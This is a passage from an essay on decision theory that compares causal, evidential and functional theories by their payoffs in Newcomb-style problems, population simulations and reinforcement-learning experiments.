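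If we count the prize, the believer is $1,000 ahead. But another eccentric could pay people to believe that 2 + 2 = 4, and a third could pay them to believe that 2 + 2 = 6. Success would then depend on which eccentric the agent met. We could weigh the prize against what the belief costs elsewhere. Suppose the believer keeps paying $4.50 for two purses with two dollar coins in each, expecting to find $5. She loses 50 cents each time, so 2,000 purchases would use up the prize. If she makes fewer, she still comes out ahead, but few people would say that this makes the belief rational.

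It seems better to exclude the prize, because this keeps a theory of choice separate from a theory of belief. But we shouldn't conclude from this that false beliefs never help, since agents can still face problems that a test leaves out. Firm 1's rival responds to Firm 1's optimism, and Bob's confidence affects his jump. An agent that expects to meet such problems has reason to care about them, whether or not a decision theorist would call them fair.

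### Can winning select a theory?

Some researchers argue that we can't use "winning" to select a theory of choice or belief without relying on other principles. They consider several meanings of the word. If it means avoiding sure losses, very different agents can pass, including some without precise credences. If it means doing well in the long run, the standard only helps agents that can try things many times and see the results. If it means doing what has worked before, past success is a guide only if the future will be similar, which past success alone can't establish. And if a theory wins by giving the answers we find intuitive, we are choosing it by intuition.

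They conclude that we also need principles that we accept for other reasons, such as giving simpler hypotheses more credence. The argument over Newcomb's problem supports this conclusion. Both sides want as much money as possible and agree about what each kind of agent earns, but still disagree about which comparison matters.

The best reply is to narrow the question to which agent a designer should build if she wants it to earn as much money as possible on a known mixture of problems. The predictors will study the agent only after she has built it. Under both CDT and EDT, she should build a one-boxer for Newcomb's problem, just as an agent should commit to one box before the forecast.

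The designer can also compare theories across several problems. An EDT agent earns $979,000 more than a CDT agent in each round of Newcomb's problem and $2,000 less in each round of Wells's game with the light. EDT is therefore the better design if more than about one round in 490 is Newcomb's problem. A UDT agent that ranks its policies evidentially earns as much as the better of the two in each game, so it is at least as good a design for any mix of the games.

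This partly answers the sceptics. The designer needs credences about which problems will come up and a goal to measure success by, and can't get either from the idea of winning. But every decision theory needs inputs like these, and they don't favour one theory from the start. The comparison stops being neutral if the predictor has already forecast what the designer will build, because an EDT designer will then build a one-boxer and a CDT designer a two-boxer.

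The answer also applies only to the designer, unless the rational act for an agent already facing the boxes is whatever the best-designed agent would do. Causalists deny this, and Parfit's islander, who would die by acting on a disposition that was worth having, is a good reason to deny it.

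## Comparisons by theorem and simulation

To compare decision theories by the payoffs their followers receive, one has to choose what to vary between trials and what to hold fixed, and different choices can reverse the ranking of two theories. Some writers have spelled out these choices in equations or in the rules of a simulated population.

### Imposing one theory on everyone

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, takes the position of a policy-maker who could use education or regulation to make a whole population follow one decision theory. He describes the population with structural equations, a standard tool in statistics. Each equation computes a variable from its direct causes and a random term for everything else, and an agent is one set of values for the random terms. He calculates the effect of an intervention by replacing the equation for one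 variable with a fixed value and leaving the other equations unchanged.

His model of Newcomb's problem includes variables for the agent's decision theory, its act, the forecast, and traits such as age and education that the predictor may use. A separate variable represents the agent's subjective model, meaning its beliefs about the problem. The forecast can depend on the traits and on the decision theory, perhaps because the theory affects the agent's body language. It can't depend on the act, which comes later.

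His measure of a theory is the average payoff if everyone followed it:

$1,000 × P(two-boxing) + $1,000,000 × P(forecast of one-boxing)

If the subjective models are correct and the predictor is accurate enough, a CDT population takes both boxes and an EDT population takes one. CDT then earns more if switching the population from EDT to CDT raises the chance of a two-boxing forecast by less than 0.001, the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger.

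A predictor who is 99% accurate about both populations gives a Δ of 0.98, which puts EDT ahead by $979,000. If she looks only at age and education, which the switch doesn't change, Δ is 0 and CDT is ahead by $1,000. Her past accuracy doesn't show which case applies, because she may have been right for years about people who chose their own theories and still fail to notice when a government changes their theories.

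Sjölander also considers theories that tell people to take both boxes with some probability p. If q(p) is the chance that the predictor then forecasts two-boxing, the average payoff is

$1,000 × p + $1,000,000 × (1 − q(p))

An extra percentage point of two-boxing earns $10 on average, and an extra percentage point of two-boxing forecasts costs $10,000. So the best policy depends on the slope of q, which is how quickly the forecasts respond to the rate of two-boxing. Nobody should take both boxes if the slope is above 0.001 everywhere, and everybody should if it is below 0.001 everywhere.

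Sjölander says the best policy between these extremes is the one where the slope of q(p) is 0.001. With q(p) = p², that happens at p = 0.0005, and people earn 25 cents more on average than if nobody took both boxes. But this works only when the slope rises with p. With q(p) = 0.002p − 0.001p², the slope is 0.001 at p = 0.5, where people earn $250 less on average than at either extreme.

### When the subjective models are wrong

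Sjölander finds that no general ranking of the theories follows if agents have false beliefs about the problem. His analysis of Newcomb's problem assumes correct models, but his equations can be used to work out what could happen without them. Suppose everyone in a CDT population wrongly thinks that their choice fixes the forecast. They all take one box, and if the predictor foresees this with 99% accuracy, they average $990,000. Suppose also that everyone in an EDT population wrongly thinks that the predictor tosses a coin. They all take both boxes and average $11,000. The CDT population averages $979,000 more, although neither theory's recommendation for a given set of beliefs has changed.

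A decision theory can also affect its followers' beliefs. Sjölander suggests that CDT agents might think more carefully about causes than EDT agents do. If so, imposing CDT on people would change both their choices and the accuracy of their beliefs.

He proves that when the relevant models are correct and a theory affects payoffs only through acts, CDT does at least as well as EDT, and his own "personal decision theory" does at least as well as any other theory. His version of CDT recommends the act with the best average result in the population, while personal decision theory recommends the act that is best for the particular agent. If smoking would benefit 60% of people and harm the rest, his version of CDT recommends smoking to everyone, but personal decision theory recommends it only to the 60% who would benefit.

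Sjölander suspects that some authors already mean something like this by CDT. If so, much of the advantage comes from his narrower definition of CDT. The second result doesn't extend to Newcomb's problem, where the agent's theory affects both the prediction and the choice. An agent who follows personal decision theory takes both boxes there and earns the same as one who follows CDT, provided the predictor treats them alike.

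### What one person can gain

A measure that changes everyone's theory at once can credit the theory with money that no single follower could have obtained. In Neal's impersonal version of Newcomb's problem, whether everyone's opaque box is full depends on one forecast of what most people would do. Each person gets $1,000,000 in an EDT population and $1,000 in a CDT population, so Sjölander's measure favours EDT by $999,000. A government might reasonably promote EDT here, but each citizen would still be $1,000 better off ignoring the campaign.

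Neal uses the impersonal problem to argue for two-boxing. The argument starts from the smoking lesion and changes the source of the correlation in stages.

| Source of the correlation | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| A lesion causes cancer and a desire to smoke | Smoke | Smoke, if the agent notices the desire |
| A lesion causes cancer and influences which decision rule people use | Smoke | Refrain |
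| One forecast for everybody, based on what most people would do | Take both boxes | Take one box |
| A forecast for each person, based on categories such as education | Take both boxes | Take one box |

CDT and EDT lead to different choices when the lesion influences which decision rule people use. Neal imagines that everyone wants to smoke and knows that smoking is correlated with cancer but doesn't cause it. Interviews show no difference between the beliefs and desires of smokers and non-smokers. The remaining explanation is that people with the lesion tend to use a rule, such as CDT, that leads them to smoke. The tickle defence then fails, because no craving reveals the lesion before the agent decides. An EDT agent would get evidence that it has the lesion only by deciding to smoke, so it refrains.

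Ellery Eells objected to cases like this, arguing that rational people all use the correct rule, so a lesion can't influence which rule they use. Neal replies that decades of argument about Newcomb's problem show that careful people can use the wrong rule for a long time, whichever rule that is. Neal seems right, and Eells's assumption would also make Newcomb's problem trivial, because every participant would make the same choice.

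In the impersonal problem, EDT favours one box because people treat their own choice as evidence about the majority. Suppose a participant knows that the share of one-boxers is either 70% or 30%, and thinks these equally likely. If she sees herself as typical, then on deciding to take one box, her credence that one-boxers are the majority becomes

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7

She therefore expects $700,000 from taking one box and $301,000 from taking both. But the argument from riches now supports two-boxing, because two-boxers are richer than one-boxers whichever group is larger. It supports one-boxing only when the predictor makes a separate forecast for each person.

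Neal hopes that readers who would smoke in the original lesion problem will apply the same causal reasoning through to the last row. Readers who would smoke only because of the tickle defence have no reason to do this, since the defence no longer applies once the lesion influences decision rules. Neal suspects that people reach their answer by causal reasoning and invent the tickle defence afterwards to explain it. That may be true of many people, but an evidentialist can consistently refrain from smoking in the second case and take one box in the last two.

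An evidentialist might also doubt that a predictor who uses broad categories can foresee what someone like her will do. Neal calculates how far a participant should trust a predictor who is right 70% of the time if she has a private trait that the predictor doesn't use. In one set of these calculations, where the predictor uses two categories of equal size, she should put the chance of a correct forecast at 0.70 if half the population shares her trait, but at about 0.56 if only a fifth does. EDT still recommends taking one box at 0.56, because it does so whenever the chance is above 0.5005.

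### Letting the theories compete

Another approach puts followers of different theories in the same population, where a theory tends to become more common if its followers earn more. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) simulates this. In each generation, 1% of the agents reproduce and 1% die, with high earners more likely to reproduce and low earners more likely to die. Another 0.1% switch to a random type. Within a run, the mix of theories changes, but the rules of the game and the accuracy with which others can read the agents stay fixed.

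One simulation uses the game with two transparent boxes. It starts with 3,000 agents, half following FDT and half CDT, and runs for 100 generations of 100 rounds each. The smaller prize is 1,000, the larger is 10,000, and the predictor is 99% accurate. An agent that would leave the smaller prize when it sees the larger one averages 9,910 a round, and an agent that would take both averages 1,100. FDT quickly spreads. Even if every agent starts with CDT, random changes introduce FDT, and after 200 generations the population looks the same as if the two theories had started with equal shares.

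Topper then draws the prizes and the predictor's accuracy at random. FDT quickly comes to dominate in three of six runs. Leaving the smaller prize is the better choice only if its ratio to the larger one is below (2r − 1)/r, where r is the predictor's accuracy. At 60% accuracy, the smaller prize must be less than a third of the larger. Otherwise, FDT agents also take both boxes, so neither theory has an advantage.

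Because reproduction depends on earnings, the simulation mostly turns a difference in average earnings into a difference in population size. A causal decision theorist can accept all these results and answer them the same way as the original argument from riches.

In another simulation, 10,000 agents meet in pairs to play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 1. Some agents always defect, as CDT recommends, some always cooperate, and the rest follow FDT. Before choosing, each agent receives a signal of its opponent's type that is right 90% of the time. FDT agents cooperate only when the signal shows another FDT agent. With equal numbers of each type, the average earnings per game are:

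- FDT agents: 6.8
- agents that always defect: 6.1
- agents that always cooperate: 3.1

FDT comes to dominate the population. With these payoffs, a signal that is right about 65% of the time is enough, but at 60% or below, FDT agents always defect and have no advantage. FDT also comes to dominate when defectors heavily outnumber it at the start, but only because random changes keep adding FDT agents. When Topper switches these changes off, defectors continue to outnumber FDT agents by about nine to one.

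### What happens when types are hidden

FDT's success in the Prisoner's Dilemma depends on the agents' ability to read one another's types. Topper defends this assumption by noting that poker players read faces and that computer programs might inspect each other's code. But no agent in the simulation can fake its signal. If a defector were taken for an FDT agent as often as real FDT agents are, it would average 9.4 against FDT agents, who average only 6.7 against one another. Such defectors would therefore spread unless something penalised them.

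Topper says that FDT can never do worse than CDT in this setting. That stops being true if we remove the signal. Suppose a tournament has 99 agents that choose at the policy level and one CDT agent. They meet in random pairs, with the same payoffs as before, and nobody can tell who is who. The 99 agents reason alike and know this. If they all defect, each gets 4. If they all cooperate, each averages 6.94, because nearly every opponent cooperates too, so they cooperate. The CDT agent defects against each of them and gets 10, the best result in the tournament. If it cooperated too, it would get 7.

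As long as the policy-level agents cooperate, each CDT agent averages about 3.06 more than they do, however many CDT agents there are. Cooperating earns the policy-level agents slightly over 4 when there are 49 CDT agents, but would earn them slightly under 4 when there are 50, so they then defect and everybody gets 4. If earnings determined which agents reproduced, CDT would spread until it made up about half the population, and then neither type would have an advantage.

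Sjölander's measure reverses the ranking of the two theories. Agents earn 7 each in a population of only policy-level agents and 4 each in a population of only CDT agents. Everyone in the tournament knows the rules and the numbers, so the disagreement has nothing to do with false beliefs. Someone choosing a theory for everyone would pick the policy-level one, but someone choosing for a single selfish agent would pick CDT.

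### Agents that learn from rewards

The agents in these comparisons start with a decision theory, but many artificial agents learn what to do by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what such agents learn when rewards depend on their policy as well as on their acts.

Their opening example is a self-driving car. Suppose the car picks at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers don't know which it has picked. Careful days may bring fewer accidents and only slightly longer journeys, so careful driving looks better in this experiment. But if every car of that type then drives carefully, other drivers will learn this and cut in front of them. The experiment varied the car's acts while keeping its reputation fixed, so it couldn't measure the effects of a policy of careful driving.

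Bell and colleagues study learners that estimate the reward from each act and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the chance that the predictor forecasts one-boxing equals the learner's rate of one-boxing. The opaque box holds 10 or nothing, and the transparent box holds 5. At every rate of one-boxing, taking both boxes earns 5 more on average than taking only the opaque box. But a learner that always takes one box gets 10 a round, while one that always takes both gets 5.

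Suppose the learner begins by nearly always taking one box. When it occasionally takes both, it usually gets 15, so it raises its estimate for two-boxing and does it more often. This makes the predictor leave the opaque box empty more often. Both acts now earn less, but two-boxing still earns more than one-boxing, so the learner keeps two-boxing more often.

Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, and its estimates become accurate for every act, the policy must be ratifiable. Taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy in this problem, so the learner gets half of what it could have. A coordination game against an opponent who follows the same policy as the learner can have several ratifiable policies. In one example, both players get 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. "Always choose B" is ratifiable, so the theorem allows the learner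 to settle on it and get 1 instead of 2.

Some learners never settle on a policy. If Death knows only the traveller's probabilities in Death in Damascus, the best policy is to choose each city half the time, which is also the only ratifiable one. One common kind of learner picks the act with the highest estimated value except for occasional random trials, so it can't settle on an even mixture. Another kind can mix its acts more smoothly, but Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three acts where it doesn't settle either. The only ratifiable policy there is to choose each act a third of the time, but whenever the learner gets close to that mixture, what it learns moves it away again.

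### Planning for the worst case

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) respond to results like these in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* with an agent that ranks whole policies. It uses infra-Bayesianism, a framework for agents that cannot reliably assign probabilities to some possibilities. The agent keeps a set of models of the world, works out how each policy would do under the model least favourable to it, and picks the policy with the best result.

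In tests on a version of Newcomb's problem with prizes of $1 and $10, the agent consistently finds the best policy, which is one-boxing if the predictor's accuracy is above 55%. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing earns $9.90 on average, compared with $1.10 for always taking both boxes.

This is weaker evidence for the framework than it may seem. Aryal and colleagues tell the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it has nothing to learn. It also has only one model to consider, so planning for the worst case makes no difference. Any agent that ranked policies by their expected payoffs would do equally well. Aryal and colleagues don't run CDT or EDT agents for comparison. They acknowledge that EDT would take one box too, but argue that it would do so for the wrong reason.

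Their other experiments have no predictor and use two slot-machine arms. In the first, one arm pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and these probabilities can change unpredictably at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees it an average of at least 0.4 a pull. At worst, it falls 0.3 short of the best choice, while an agent that sticks to the first arm can fall 0.5 short. But the Bayesian agents used for comparison are each certain of one extreme pair of probabilities. A Bayesian agent that treated all the allowed probabilities as equally likely would also pull the second arm, as the paper points out.

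The last experiment is more informative. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to find out which is which. In a safe world, these are the only payoffs. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also has some chance of costing the agent 1,000. The Bayesian agents start with a credence that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign this a probability. "Greedy" agents choose the arm with the highest expected payoff. Agents using Thompson sampling pick a possible world at random according to their credences and act as if it were the real one. Regret is how much less an agent is expected to earn than someone who knew the true world.

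| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Starting credence in "risky" | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.99 | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 |
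| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 1.5% | 1.6 |

With an accurate starting credence, the greedy Bayesian agent matches the infra-Bayesian one in risky worlds and does far better in safe ones. The infra-Bayesian agent's regret of 39.6 equals the regret from choosing the worse arm 99 times in a safe world. Its caution makes it do better only than a Bayesian agent whose starting credence is badly wrong. So the experiment gives a designer a reason to use the cautious rule if she can't trust the credences she would otherwise build in.

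### Would the agent keep its own design?

A designer might also care whether an agent that can rewrite itself would keep the decision theory she gave it. Yudkowsky and Soares pointed out that a CDT agent would give up CDT for future Newcomb problems.

An updateless agent has no reason to change its design if payoffs depend only on its policy. Any new design would lead it to follow some policy, and its present design already follows the one with the highest expected payoff under its prior. Because the agent uses the same prior to judge new designs, it cannot rate any of them higher. This holds even after Omega's coin has landed tails. Switching to a design that refuses to pay would then save the agent $100, but "switch to that design on tails" is itself a policy, and its expected payoff under the prior is lower than that of paying.

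The lone defector's success in the tournament doesn't change this. Suppose all 99 policy-level agents are offered a switch to CDT. Because they reason alike, they would all accept or all refuse. Accepting would cut their average from 6.94 to 4, so they would refuse.

The argument assumes that payoffs depend only on the agent's policy, which would be false if an eccentric offered a prize for using CDT. It also assumes that the agent can work out which policy is best. An agent that expects to make mistakes in future, as Ann did when she refused to see the first coin toss, might do better to hand its decisions to a simpler program. If an agent keeps its design, that doesn't show the design is good, since an agent with a badly mistaken prior would use that prior to judge the alternatives.

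### False beliefs or the choice rule?

We can find out why one agent earned more than another by giving both the same accurate beliefs and checking whether the gap remains. It remains in the transparent-box simulation, where the FDT and CDT agents already agree about the predictor, so the difference comes from how they choose.

In Topper's third simulation, each agent picks a number from 0 to 100 and earns more the closer it comes to two-thirds of the average. At first, a third of the agents pick at random, a third follow CDT and a third follow FDT. Topper assumes that a CDT agent can't work out what other CDT agents will pick, so it leaves them out of its estimate of the average. CDT agents therefore pick 23.68. FDT agents count everybody and pick 21.05, which is exactly two-thirds of the average if the random picks average 50. FDT's share of the population levels off at about 78%, and CDT's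 at about 22%.

Topper concedes that this treatment of CDT is rather shallow. Nothing in CDT prevents an agent from having accurate beliefs about other CDT agents. If everyone who isn't picking at random expects the other non-random players to pick 20, the average is 30 and two-thirds of it is 20. CDT and FDT agents would then both pick 20 and earn the same. FDT's advantage in this game comes from the mistaken beliefs that Topper gave the CDT agents.

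An agent can also succeed in a simulation because of a false belief without the results showing it. Suppose we add some CDT agents to the transparent-box game who wrongly believe that taking both prizes will set off an alarm and lose them everything. Like FDT agents, they leave the 1,000 whenever they see the 10,000, so both types average 9,910 and spread equally fast. We could tell them apart by adding rounds with no predictor, in which both boxes are always full. FDT agents would take 11,000 in those rounds and the mistaken agents only 10,000, so FDT agents would gradually replace them.

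Bell and colleagues' learners can gain from a false belief too, if we count an estimate of an act's reward as a belief. Their theorem about ratifiable policies requires accurate estimates for every act, including acts the learner has given up. Suppose a learner starts with estimates of 8 for taking one box and 5 for taking both, and never experiments. It takes one box, gets 10 every time and never finds out that taking both would now bring 15. A learner that keeps experimenting does find out, and if it settles on a policy, it ends up earning 5. Both learners pick the act with the highest estimate, so the first earns more only because one of its estimates is wrong. An agent that compared whole policies could know about the 15 and still take one box, because it would also know that a policy of taking both earns 5.
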